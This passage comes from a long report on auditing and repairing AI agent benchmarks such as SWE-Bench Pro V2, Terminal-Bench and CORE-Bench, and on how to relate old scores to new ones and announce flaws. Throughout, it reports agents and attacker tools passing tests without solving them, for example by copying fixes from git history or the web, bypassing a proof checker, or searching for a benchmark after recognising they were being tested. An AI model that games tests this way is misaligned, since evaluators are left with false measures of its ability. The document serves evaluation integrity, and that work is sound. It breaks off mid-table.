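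The repair process was poorly suited to finding this fault because its checks used official patches, empty patches and blind solvers, but not plausible but incorrect patches. Scale AI's team discarded 33 tasks with inadequate tests, but the engineers did not write new tests, so any weak tests the audits missed went into the release unchanged.

Terminal-Bench 4.1 resisted the same kind of attack much better. Rajan's attacker found exploits on 2 of 62 tasks, and only after reading the verifier. One task drew its secret text from sentences the agent could also read, and the other accepted a mathematical proof after the attacker had bypassed part of the proof checker. Both rates come from one attempt per setting, so an attacker that could see its results and try again would probably find more.

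An exploit that an attacker can find isn't necessarily one that agents have used. Rajan's attacker was told to pass without solving the task, while an agent on a leaderboard normally tries to solve it. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, the attacker found exploits on 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%). Rajan then examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. Some of those could be honest mistakes that the tests missed.

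However, the 0.9% depends heavily on a strict standard of proof. Of the 1,344 patches, 542 behaved differently from the official one on something the instruction required. Two model reviewers agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12. TestJack, a different audit method, rejects 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts. Its models, attempts and confirmation rule differ, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap is large enough that people could reasonably disagree widely about how many passes are wrong.

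The V2 finding is more useful as a list of tasks to repair, and it would be a mistake to subtract 23 points from anyone's score. For each of the 23 tasks, Rajan produced a test that accepts the official patch and rejects the exploit. But added tests can themselves be faulty. In an earlier experiment on SWE-bench Verified, 65 of 105 model-written tests rejected the official fix. Even a test that accepts the official fix may require something the instruction doesn't state, which was the main defect on 141 of the tasks that Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded. A maintainer who adds a test should therefore repeat the blind solve.

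### Terminal-Bench 2.1

Terminal-Bench's maintainers repaired faulty tasks without discarding any. Terminal-Bench (2026) announced version 2.1 on 6 May, with changes to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Version 2.0 had gone through human review, model-assisted review and exploit testing before its release, but within months users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. Those reports led to many of the repairs, and Z.ai's edited version contributed to 11 of them.

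Buchanan, who led the release, and colleagues sort the faults into three overlapping groups. In 16 tasks, the instruction and the verifier did not match. In 12, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed. In 8, the set-up or resource limits could prevent a correct solution from finishing reliably. Where resources were the problem, the maintainers generally raised the limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and verifier needed.

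The maintainers' two accounts don't quite match. The announcement lists 9 tasks with changed dependencies, while Buchanan and colleagues list 12. For one database task, the announcement describes a mismatch between two dialects of SQL, a database query language, while Buchanan and colleagues describe an unstated rule against altering the database file. Both descriptions may be accurate, but one complete record for each task would better help users understand why a score had changed.

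Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, at 12.1 points, and moved up three places, while the two weakest agents lost ground. The usual gain was much smaller. Across agents, pass rates on the 28 revised tasks averaged 34.6% before the repairs and 48.1% afterwards. On the full benchmark that is worth

28 × (48.1 − 34.6) / 89 ≈ 4.2 points.

Five tasks account for 3.4 of those points. Two of them require a single file that works in two programming languages, and for these the maintainers changed only the tests. Pass rates rose from 5% to 80% on one and from 5% to 67% on the other, so agents had evidently been writing valid programs that the old tests rejected.

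Pass rates fell on 10 tasks. The largest drop, from 53.3% to 36.7%, was on a task where a broken build had left the verifier without a correct answer to compare with, so it accepted wrong ones. The other nine drops were under 7 points. On three of those tasks, the maintainers had changed only the reference solution, which agents don't see, so drops of this size are probably variation between runs.

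### Whether to edit the test or the instruction

When an instruction and a test disagreed, Terminal-Bench's maintainers usually changed the test, the opposite of the rule for SWE-Bench Pro V2. They argue that telling agents what the grader expects reveals part of the solution, while a more tolerant grader leaves the task as hard as its author intended. Z.ai had mostly edited the instructions, and the maintainers adopted its repair on only 4 of the 11 tasks it had corrected. They also left out Z.ai's changes for one scaffold, including a note on five tasks telling agents that they could not read images, which would have held back any agent that could.

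Both policies are defensible, and the origin of the tests explains some of the difference. SWE-Bench Pro's tests come from the developers' own fixes, so they are evidence of what the project needed. On Terminal-Bench, people write the instructions and tests for the benchmark itself, so there is less reason to assume the tests are right. Editing a test seems better when it rejects valid solutions over an incidental detail. But a more tolerant test can also accept wrong solutions, so the maintainer has to run some wrong solutions against it to check.

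One Terminal-Bench task shows that editing the instruction doesn't remove that risk either. The agent has to write a program that samples from a given probability distribution. For version 2.1, the maintainers revised the instruction and the reference solution but not the tests, and the pass rate rose from 31.7% to 58.3%. Rajan replayed 142 passing attempts from the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard and found four wrong passes, one of them on this kind of program. The program gave wrong results for lopsided distributions, but the verifier tested it only on the standard normal distribution. Version 2.1 fixes none of the four wrong passes, so some of the task's new passes may also be wrong.

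Rajan chose most of the tasks for that replay because their tests checked few of the stated requirements, so the rate of 4 in 142 is probably higher than the rate for the whole leaderboard.

The audit software that Buchanan and colleagues used would have missed some of the faults by itself. Compared with the final release, it had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%, which works out at 35 flagged tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the maintainers changed. These figures may be too high, since the software had helped to choose which tasks to repair. In a fairer test on 34 tasks from another collection, Harbor-Index, people reviewed every task whether or not the software had flagged it. They confirmed 12 of its 14 flags but also found defects it had missed, including a wrong reference answer. The software is therefore useful for deciding which tasks to review first, but tasks it doesn't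 flag may still have defects.

### Later Terminal-Bench versions

Terminal-Bench's *Benchmarks* page listed both version 2.0 and its successor, 2.1, as active while version 3.0 was in development. The maintainers have since moved to frequent updates. For version 4.0, they fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight had public solutions, and two had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Models refused to attempt another two, and the last two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

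Agents could exploit only the tasks with public solutions. Removing the two easiest tasks lowers the scores of agents that used to pass them, even though their grading was sound. The maintainers also gave every task the same eight-hour time limit, which changes the ability being tested because agents no longer have to be fast. When Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limits on version 2.1 by up to 32 times, most of a 20-point gap between two scaffolds running GPT-5.4 disappeared.

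Version 4.0 introduced a rule for version numbers. A change in the first number means the tasks, instructions or resources have changed, so users must run their agents again. A change in the second means only the verifier has changed, so they can regrade stored attempts. A change in the third means old results remain valid. Under this rule, version 2.1 would have needed a new first number, since it changed the instructions on 11 tasks and some resource limits. Version 4.1 should differ from 4.0 only in its grading.

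Users can tell from the rule how much work they need to do to get a comparable score, but only if the person quoting the score includes the full version number rather than just "Terminal-Bench 4".

### CORE-Bench v1.1

CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code and data from a published scientific paper, and the agent has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. The benchmark's maintainers corrected it only after agents had almost solved it. According to Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard*, Opus 4.5 did far better in a scaffold that used Claude Code than in the maintainers' own, especially after they corrected a few grading errors by hand. They then declared the benchmark solved.

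Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that a benchmark in this position is still worth repairing. They used language models to help read the logs of strong agents and found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. Seven had grading faults, such as rejecting an unrounded version of the right number, and four were unsolvable, for example because the data was no longer online. Twenty tasks, including four of the 15 with errors, had shortcuts that let an agent take the answer from existing files without running the paper's code.

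The team removed 16 tasks, edited 15, left 14 unchanged and added 10 new ones, which brought version 1.1 to 39 tasks. Most of the faults in the tasks had been hard to see earlier because weaker agents got stuck on installing software and rarely got far enough to find a shortcut or have a correct answer rejected.

Nadgir and colleagues distinguished shortcuts from efficient work. They left a task unchanged if an agent ran only the code it needed for the answer, but treated the task as flawed if the agent copied a result that was already in the files. They also made the grader more tolerant of rounding and allowed several answers to ambiguous questions.

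Closing shortcuts should lower scores, while making the grader more tolerant should raise them. The table of 20 runs in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* covers only version 1.1, so it doesn't show how much either change affected a particular agent's score. Top scores remained very high, with Opus 4.6 reaching 100% in the maintainers' scaffold and several OpenAI set-ups reaching 97.4% (38 of 39 tasks). The 95% interval for 97.4% runs from 86.8% to 99.5%, so the order of the leading entries means very little. Lower down, the benchmark still shows large differences between scaffolds. GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 94.9% in Codex and 51.3% in the maintainers' scaffold.

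The new version also has a different mix of subjects. Medical science went from 13 of 45 tasks to 16 of 39, while computer science fell from 18 to 13. An agent that is better at medical code could therefore score higher on version 1.1 even if none of the repairs affected it. Agents also still have full web access, and because the tasks come from published papers, they may be able to look up some of the results without running the code.

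## Relating new scores to old ones

Correcting a benchmark leaves its users with two sets of scores. Launch posts and charts still show scores from the old version, while new models often have scores only on the new one. Comparing the two sets requires results from the same models on both versions. Maintainers can collect these most easily when they release the corrected version, while the older models are still available.

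### Splitting one change in score into steps

In an invented example, a model passes 300 of 500 tasks on the old version of a benchmark and 288 of 400 on the corrected one. The maintainer made three changes and measured the model after each:

| Stage | Passes | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 300 of 500 | 60% | – |
| Restrict access to fixes | 250 of 500 | 50% | −10 |
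| Drop 100 faulty tasks | 220 of 400 | 55% | +5 |
| Repair instructions and grading | 288 of 400 | 72% | +17 |

The score rose 12 points, from 60% to 72%, even though closing the exploit lowered it by 10 points. The faulty tasks had lowered the old score by more than the exploit had raised it. A reader who saw only the two scores might not realize that the exploit had inflated the old one.

Maintainers can recalculate scores after dropping tasks, but they have to run the agent again after restricting access. If they repair the grading, they can regrade stored patches, but the agent has to reattempt every task whose instructions changed. At $2.90 per task, as on SWE-Bench Pro V2, running the 500 tasks with restricted access and then the 400 repaired ones would cost about $2,600.

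How much each correction changes the score also depends on which comes first. An agent that copies the official fix can pass a task whose tests reject every other correct solution, so some exploited passes are probably on faulty tasks. Suppose 20 of the 50 exploited passes are on such tasks. If the maintainer drops the faulty tasks first, the score rises to 62.5% (250 of 400), and closing the exploit then lowers it by 7.5 points instead of 10. The 10-point figure is more useful for judging earlier claims, because those claims covered all 500 tasks.

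The same conversion won't work for every model. Suppose a second model scored 55% on the old version without using the exploit. Restricting access doesn't change its score, dropping the faulty tasks raises it to 60%, and the repairs raise it to 77%. The second model used to trail the first by 5 points and now leads by 5. Adding the first model's 12-point gain to the second model's old score would have given 67%, which is 10 points too low.

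### Methods for connecting two versions

Maintainers have five main ways to keep old scores usable:

| Method | What it holds fixed | Cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run anchor models on both versions | Model, scaffold and settings | Two runs per model | The developer has retired the model, or the old scaffold no longer works |
| Re-grade stored work | What the agent produced | Computing time for the tests | Patches are missing, or the instructions or access changed |
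| Report the tasks common to both versions | The list of tasks | A recalculation | Only the total score survives, or the shared tasks changed |
| Freeze the old board under its version number | The old entries and rules | Upkeep of the old files | People quote a score without its version |
| Publish results per task | The record of each result | Very little | Submitters sent only a total |

An anchor model is a model that the maintainer runs on both versions. For tasks that appear in both, let b be the number it passed only on the old version and c the number it passed only on the new one. With n shared tasks, the change in score and its approximate standard error are

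d = (c − b) / n

SE = √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n.

For the model that SWE-Bench Pro Verified tested with the leaks blocked, b is 186 and c is 15. If the comparison covered all 731 tasks, the change was −23.4 points with a standard error of 1.7, far too large to be chance. Smaller changes are harder to distinguish from chance. In tests by Dan and colleagues, GLM-5.3 scored 0.9 points higher in one scaffold than in another, with different results on 36 of the 642 tasks. The 95% interval for the difference was −0.9 to 2.8 points, which includes zero.

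Testing one model under both the old and new setups is rarely enough to relate their scores. Scale AI relied on one model in October 2025, when it added a second scaffold, mini-swe-agent, to SWE-Bench Pro. It said Sonnet 4.5's results were comparable to those with the original scaffold, SWE-agent. The top five entries on Scale AI's version 1 leaderboard now all use mini-swe-agent, and none of them is Sonnet 4.5. Dan and colleagues later tested three models in three scaffolds each. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but 7.5 for Inkling, so testing only GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 would have understated how much the scaffold affected Inkling's score.

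The change of scaffold may also have affected how easily agents found the git-history leak. According to Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, SWE-agent hid the history folder from file listings and mini-swe-agent did not. Morph cites a user's report from March 2026 in which Opus 4.6 exploited the leak on 21 of 100 tasks under mini-swe-agent. If Sonnet 4.5 didn't look for the history under either scaffold, its matching scores would not have revealed this difference.

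Anchors should therefore include models that use the exploit heavily and models that hardly use it, and both groups should include strong and weak models where possible. They also need to remain available. Morph reports that OpenAI retired GPT-5.4, which is second on the version 1 board, from its Codex scaffold on 31 August 2026. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, and the board includes several, such as Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b. But those two scored only 27.7% and 16.2%, so we can learn little from them about how a repair affects the leading models.

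Maintainers can re-grade old submissions without access to the model, as the corrections by Yu and colleagues showed. SWE-bench uses a separate parser for each project to read test results from logs. If only a parser is wrong, a maintainer who kept the logs can parse them again without rerunning the tests. But re-grading can't remove an exploit's effect when the agent copied a correct fix, because the copied patch also passes the new tests.

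Per-task results let anyone compare scores on shared tasks, even years later. Epoch AI used such results from the SWE-bench leaderboard to check that leaving out 16 unreliable tasks hardly affects scores. At least one earlier run on that leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16, so they weren't all impossible. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset. If maintainers did this for existing entries, readers could see which old results depended on the faulty tasks, though the second score would still count exploited passes on the remaining tasks.

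Freezing a leaderboard preserves the evidence behind old claims, including any inflated scores. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, keeps its SWE-bench leaderboard online under the label "Archived Benchmark". SWE-Bench Pro's old tasks also remain available as v1.0, according to Morph, but the dataset now loads V2 by default. Someone who reruns an old script without specifying a version could therefore get 642 tasks instead of 731 and mistakenly compare the result with old scores.

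### Cursor's paired runs

Cursor's tests are a good example of how to relate scores from before and after a change in what models can access. Jain ran the same models on SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual in both an ordinary harness and a stricter one that hid the git history and blocked most network access.

The table shows some of the results. Ranks are out of all 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain tested on SWE-bench Multilingual.

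| Model and effort | Multilingual, ordinary | Multilingual, strict | Gap | Rank, ordinary to strict | Gap on Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 | 1 to 1 | 14.1 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 | 3 to 3 | – |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 | 9 to 18 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 | 10 to 11 | – |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 | 11 to 13 | – |
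| Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 | 15 to 8 | under 1 |

Across the 18 combinations, the average gap on SWE-bench Multilingual is about 4.0 points. Subtracting 4 points from every old score would leave Opus 4.8 about 5 points too high and put Opus 4.6 almost 4 points too low.

The gaps also affect how much progress there appears to be between models. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the ordinary harness but by 6.0 in the strict one, so more than half of the apparent improvement disappears when the extra access is removed. The smaller lead is a better estimate of how much more Opus 4.8 can do without looking up fixes, though the model may also remember some fixes from training.

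Cursor restricted access to the web and the git history at the same time, so its runs don't show how much each contributed. Its audit of 731 Opus 4.8 trajectories suggests that the web contributed more, since the agent found fixes there about six times as often as in the git history. A third run with only the history closed would have separated the two effects.

Part of the gap could come from losing earlier commits and online documentation, which honest agents also use, in which case the exploit raised scores by less than the gap. But closing the harness doesn't remove every clue. In one task about jq, a data-processing tool, the agent couldn't reproduce the bug because the container had a newer version of the program. It concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and started looking for the fix.

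Cursor's commercial interest warrants some caution, since the company sells Composer 2.5 and Jain recommends private benchmarks such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But Composer 2.5 came last of the 18 in the strict runs, so Cursor is unlikely to have designed them to favor its own model.

### Version numbers and change logs

Users can only apply a measured gap if they know which version produced each score. Epoch AI's change log for SWE-bench Verified states whether each update should affect existing results:

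| Version | Date in 2026 | Change | Stated effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | 12 February | New scaffold, environments and token limits | Large improvement; Epoch re-ran key models |
| 2.0.1 | 13 February | Updated evaluation software | None expected |
| 2.0.2 | 13 February | Added scaffolds and newer tools; corrected token counts for Google models | None expected, because the changes did not apply to models already tested |
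| 2.0.3 | 6 March | Tidied how newer OpenAI models receive tools | None expected |

According to the log, results from 2.0.1 and 2.0.3 should be comparable, while older ones are not. Epoch's default graph shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards, which prevents accidental comparisons across the break. But "none expected" is an untested judgement. Re-running one model after each update would test it, though this may be excessive for a software update that doesn't touch the tasks.

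For the large change, the log records a significant improvement in scores but not its size. Since Epoch re-ran key models, it should have scores from before and after the change for at least some of them. Listing these together in the log would let readers see how much the old set-up had lowered each model's score.

The version numbers on SWE-bench's leaderboard refer to mini-swe-agent, the scaffold used to compare models, not to the tasks or containers. Results from versions 1.x and 2.x may differ because 1.x reads commands from a model's text, while 2.x gives models a formal way to call tools. Version 1.x also set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero where possible, whereas 2.x leaves it at the default.

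SWE-bench also warns that a new scaffold version number doesn't necessarily mean that anything relevant to the leaderboard has changed. More importantly, two entries with the same number could differ in whether their containers had the git-history leak, and readers can't tell unless the maintainers also record the container version.

In February 2026, SWE-bench's maintainers avoided some of these problems by running the current generation of models under one scaffold. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, values the results because they don't come from the models' developers. Such a run makes the new scores comparable with each other, but it connects them to older scores only if it includes some older models.

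Dated notices are useful even when a maintainer can't re-run old entries. *SWE Atlas*, another coding benchmark from Scale AI, has a July 2026 notice that the step limit rose from 250 to 500 for newer models. Readers can see that a newer model may have scored higher partly because it had more steps, but they can't tell how much the extra steps affected its score.

SWE-Bench Pro has had a larger change of this kind. Scale AI originally reported 23.3% for GPT-5, then 36.30% on an early results page, with no cost limit and up to 250 turns. The current board lists 41.78%, though its introduction still quotes 23.3%.

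That first score is also the starting point of a widely quoted trend. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that frontier models had improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public tasks in eight months, a rise of 57 points. If the trend started from GPT-5's latest score instead, the rise would be 38.5 points. About a third of the apparent progress may therefore come from changes in how Scale AI ran the same model. The GPT-5 runs may also have used different effort settings, so the comparison isn't exact.

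An index that combines benchmarks needs a version number as much as the benchmarks do, because changing one of them can also change the index's rankings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index in June 2026. GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73.

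### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

A maintainer can also publish results under old and new conditions side by side. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules an agent has to work out. At launch, every model on its official leaderboard used the same minimal interface, which The Decoder explains was meant to measure the model and not the human work behind a custom scaffold.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores for the model of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning and compressing long conversations. This is a scaffolding difference, not an exploit, but it creates the same problem for anyone comparing scores.

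The two best scores also come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter, a gap of 35.9 points. At low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, a gap of 80.5 points. Therefore, no single adjustment converts scores from one harness to the other, even for one model.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made the same comparison in its launch coverage. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

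GPT-5.6 Sol's scores could help relate results from the two harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on similar features. Sol gained 25 points, compared with Astra's 35.9 at maximum effort. However, OpenAI tested its own model on the public games, while ARC Prize's scores for Astra come from a set it doesn't publish. A direct comparison with Astra's 99.9% would require ARC Prize to run Sol with the adapter on that set.

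ARC Prize now plans to report both conditions for future models, and its testing policy requires a label on each result. It also publishes replays of individual games, so readers can check what a model did. New scores from the Standard harness remain comparable with those from before the adapter existed. Reporting both conditions requires a second run for each model, and Astra's best runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000.

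### SWE-Bench Pro V2 and version 1 scores

There is no published way to convert version 1 scores to V2 scores, and Dan and colleagues don't report total scores on both versions for any system. This is a missed opportunity, since they ran Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, each in two scaffolds, on all 731 tasks while looking for defects. Those runs came after some early repairs, so they would show only the effect of the later repairs.

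The paper does give partial evidence of how the scores relate. If Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 had each attempted every version 1 task once, the grading fault that wrongly failed them 44 times would by itself have lowered their scores by an average of 3.0 points. Dan and colleagues also looked at 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every set-up had failed 18 of them on version 1, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. Neither result is enough to convert a given version 1 score into a V2 score.

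All 642 tasks in V2 come from version 1, so a maintainer with task-level results could at least recalculate old scores on the shared tasks. The total score alone gives only a wide range. GPT-5.4's 59.1% on the version 1 board corresponds to 432 passes. If those passes included all 89 tasks that V2 discards, its score on the shared tasks would be 343/642, or 53.4%. If they included none of the 89, its score would be 67.3%. Even an exact recalculated score would reflect the old instructions, grading and access.

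A narrower comparison could use the 251 tasks that received only general improvements to the grading code. Their instructions didn't change, so re-grading old patches would put scores from both versions under the same grading rule. But an old patch may contain a copied fix, so measuring the effect of the exploit would still require fresh runs.

Developers' own claims offer a rough alternative for four models that Scale AI tested on V2. Morph quotes these version 1 scores from llm-stats, a site that collects scores reported by developers:

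| Model | Version 1, developer's score | V2, Scale AI's team | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 95.5% | +30.9 |
| Sonnet 5 | 63.2% | 93.2% | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.4% | 92.4% | +29.0 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 64.8% | 87.2% | +22.4 |

On version 1, the four models are within 1.6 points of each other and Haiku 5.5 is first. On V2 it is last, more than 5 points behind the next model. The table is good evidence against adding a fixed 30 points to a version 1 score, but it doesn't show why the differences vary. The repairs may have revealed a real difference that faulty tasks had hidden, or Haiku may have benefited more from the old leaks. The developers may also have used different scaffolds, effort settings or network access from Scale AI's team.

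Scale AI could still link the old and new scores properly at fairly low cost. At $2.90 per task, one run of Opus 5 on the original 731 tasks would cost about $2,100. A second run on the same tasks with the leaks closed would separate the effect of the exploit from that of the repairs. Repeating both runs with a few other models, including at least one that rarely looks up fixes, would show how much the effects vary between models.

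## Announcing the flaw and withdrawing a benchmark

Linking old scores to new ones only helps people who know that the benchmark has changed. Many users run their own copies of the tasks or quote scores from launch posts, and may never look at the official leaderboard, so the maintainer has to announce a flaw in a way that lets these people act on it. Sometimes the announcement is a withdrawal, because nobody can repair the benchmark or an organisation that recommended it has lost confidence in it.

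### What a notice should contain

Suppose the maintainer of an invented benchmark with 200 tasks finds that its containers held later versions of the projects. A useful notice could say:

- Versions: Containers 1.0 to 1.3, published between 4 March and 20 June, have the flaw. Version 1.4 does not.
- Access: Agents could read code written after the task's starting point, including some official fixes. This could make scores too high.
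- Search: We compared 6,000 stored attempts from 30 leaderboard entries with the official fixes, and two people read every match.
- Results: Four entries had 61 unearned passes between them. We set these to zero, and the attached file gives each entry's old and new scores.
- Unknown: Six other entries have no trajectories, so we flagged them. Our search could also miss an agent that read a fix and rewrote it.
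- What to do: Download version 1.4, and re-run any agent whose score you want to compare with new ones.

The versions and dates let someone who ran the benchmark in May work out whether the flaw could have affected their score. The list of unknowns keeps readers from assuming that every other entry is clean.

The notice should also say whether the flaw makes scores too high or too low, because people can easily get this wrong. OpenAI's early 2026 audit of part of SWE-bench Verified found tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes scores too low. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same audit as finding tests that incorrect solutions could pass, which would make scores too high.

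CAISI's 2025 account of cheating in its own past evaluations is a good example of how to announce a flaw. For each benchmark, it gives the number of tasks, the models and the number of successful cases of cheating found. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 passed three times by finding answers online, and o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 passed twice after reading a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix. CAISI says that people checked every successful case it reports, that its search tool may have missed others, and that the number of attempts varied between models. It also reports failed attempts to cheat, which were much more common.

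CAISI doesn't give corrected scores, but readers can estimate some of them. Each model attempted 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once, so o3's two cases could have raised its score by at most 0.4 percentage points.

The maintainers of CVE-Bench announced the flaws and the repair together, releasing version 2.0 with a post that explained which changes closed loopholes. CAISI, which runs a non-public version of the benchmark, then began adopting the changes. The post therefore helped an evaluator whose copy the maintainers didn't control.

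### Public reports and private notice

In software security, people who find a flaw often tell the maintainer privately and publish the details later, so that users can install a fix before attackers learn how the flaw works. This makes less sense for an exploit that agents already use. Agents had found the later commits in SWE-bench's containers on their own before anyone opened the public issue. Keeping the flaw secret would not have stopped them, and other evaluators would have unknowingly kept publishing affected scores.

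Private notice is more useful when no agent is known to have used the exploit. A public description could help a dishonest submitter, and agents with web access might find it during a run. It could also end up in later models' training data. The maintainer can avoid some of these risks by fixing the benchmark before publishing the description.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the affected versions and the kind of access involved immediately, but send the working exploit only to the maintainer. The person who found it can then publish the details after a fixed period, or once repaired containers are available. The deadline matters because maintainers can be slow even when a report is public. The SWE-Bench Pro images, for example, took months to fix.

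Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, took a more public approach in 2026. In April, Buntz (2026) reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the team's exploit agent had scored about 100% on six of eight benchmarks, about 98% on another and 73% on the last without solving any of the tasks.

In May, the team published an audit of ten benchmarks using BenchJack, an AI system that reads a benchmark's code, looks for flaws and builds a working exploit. Wang and colleagues report 219 flaws and near-perfect scores on nine of the ten. Their paper includes exploit code, and they released the tool. They acknowledge that people could use it to cheat on public leaderboards, and suggest maintainers use it early to find and fix the flaws themselves.

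Neither the paper nor Buntz's article appears to mention a private notice to the maintainers or a reply from them. The team wrote fixes for the benchmarks, but it isn't clear whether it offered them to the maintainers. SWE-Bench Pro V2, released five months after the paper, grades each patch in a clean container. This addresses one of the weaknesses reported in the audit, though Scale AI may have made the change for other reasons.

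The team's tests of its patches are a good reason to give maintainers time. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. After the first patch, a new exploit passed 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 171 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro. Only four of the ten patches more than halved the share of exploitable tasks. With up to three rounds of patching, the team reduced that share to below 10% on those four benchmarks. If someone publishes the details as soon as the first patch is ready, other people may be able to adapt the exploit before the maintainer has finished patching.

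The audit didn't show that any published score was wrong. Wang and colleagues say they haven't shown that leading models use these exploits in normal runs, and that some of the exploits may be hard for a model to build. A maintainer who receives such a report should announce the vulnerability but wait until someone has checked the trajectories before saying whether it affected any scores.

### Publishing trajectories without spreading answers

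Outsiders can check a maintainer's account only if they have the evidence. SWE-bench's public logs let them search leaderboard entries for use of the git history. They also found IQuest-Coder-V1's copying because IQuestLab had released the model's trajectories. But a trajectory from a successful attempt usually contains a working solution, so publishing it may also give later models the answer.

This does little extra harm to SWE-bench, because its official fixes were already public, but it could do much more harm to a benchmark whose answers are private. Information about a benchmark can also help agents that search the web. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes agents working on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information online. After processing about 30 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and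 writes), some agents recognised that they were taking a test and searched for the benchmark itself. CAISI's *Background* describes an earlier case in which Scale AI caught models looking up answers to benchmark questions, many of them hosted on the data-sharing site Hugging Face.

According to CAISI, a maintainer can publish trajectories for a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest private. It can also give solution files only to people who ask, or make them harder to collect automatically. If it can't share trajectories at all, it can still publish the settings of each run and explain how it looked for cheating.

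A subset of trajectories helps estimate how common an exploit is across the benchmark, but it can miss a flaw in a single task. If a maintainer of a 500-task benchmark publishes trajectories for 50 tasks chosen at random, a leak in one particular task has a 90% chance of not appearing in the sample. Outsiders also can't use the sample to correct each score. Giving a few independent auditors access to all the trajectories would solve both problems, as long as readers trust the auditors.

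Maintainers can also mark protected files with canaries, which are unique random strings. Developers can search their training data for these strings and remove the files. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose putting canaries in anything an agent might read to cheat during a run. If the agent then reproduces one, the maintainer knows the agent accessed something it shouldn't have. This won't catch an agent that reads the answer without repeating the canary, but it takes very little effort and should produce few false alarms.

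### CAISI's recommendations

In December 2025, CAISI published recommendations for evaluators and benchmark designers on how to address cheating. It calls them preliminary suggested practices. They cover reviewing trajectories, preventing cheating and writing clearer specifications for each benchmark.

For reviews, CAISI recommends using several language models and combining their judgements. Their disagreements help show which parts of the instructions are unclear. The models also review better with concrete examples of what they should and shouldn't flag. People should check samples of the results and save their labels so they can test later versions of the system on the same cases.

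To prevent cheating, CAISI suggests restricting internet access, removing leaked answers and adding tests that the agent hasn't seen. It now runs its coding evaluations offline. Agents in its cybersecurity evaluations have more legitimate reasons to look things up, so they can install packages and visit approved sites.

CAISI also changed its instructions to agents. In its old prompt for CVE-Bench, CAISI told agents not to look up details about the software vulnerability, but it thought downloading the program's source code was reasonable. The new rule allows this but still forbids published analyses and exploit code. Another rule requires the agent to use the vulnerability described in the task, so crashing the server in some other way counts as a failure. These changes led to fewer false alarms in CAISI's reviews.

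Evaluators then have to enforce the rules, because otherwise a model that ignores them could score higher. CAISI suggests finding and discarding the affected attempts when cheating is rare, and having the grader fail them automatically when it is common. Counting them as failures seems better in both cases because discarding them can reward cheating, though the difference is small when only a few attempts in hundreds are affected.

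Lastly, CAISI recommends that maintainers specify the tools, network access and rules for every run. If the specification is public, other people can suggest changes when they find a new loophole. This would help evaluators with private copies keep their scores comparable. The recommendations include little about how to correct scores already in circulation, but Anthropic has published some examples of such corrections.

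### Anthropic's BrowseComp corrections

Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reported the model's results on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. On 6 March, Anthropic added a correction to the change log at the front of the document after an improved search for cheating found additional "unintended solutions". Anthropic made similar corrections for Sonnet 4.6.

| Model and set-up | New cases | What Anthropic did | Score before | Score after |
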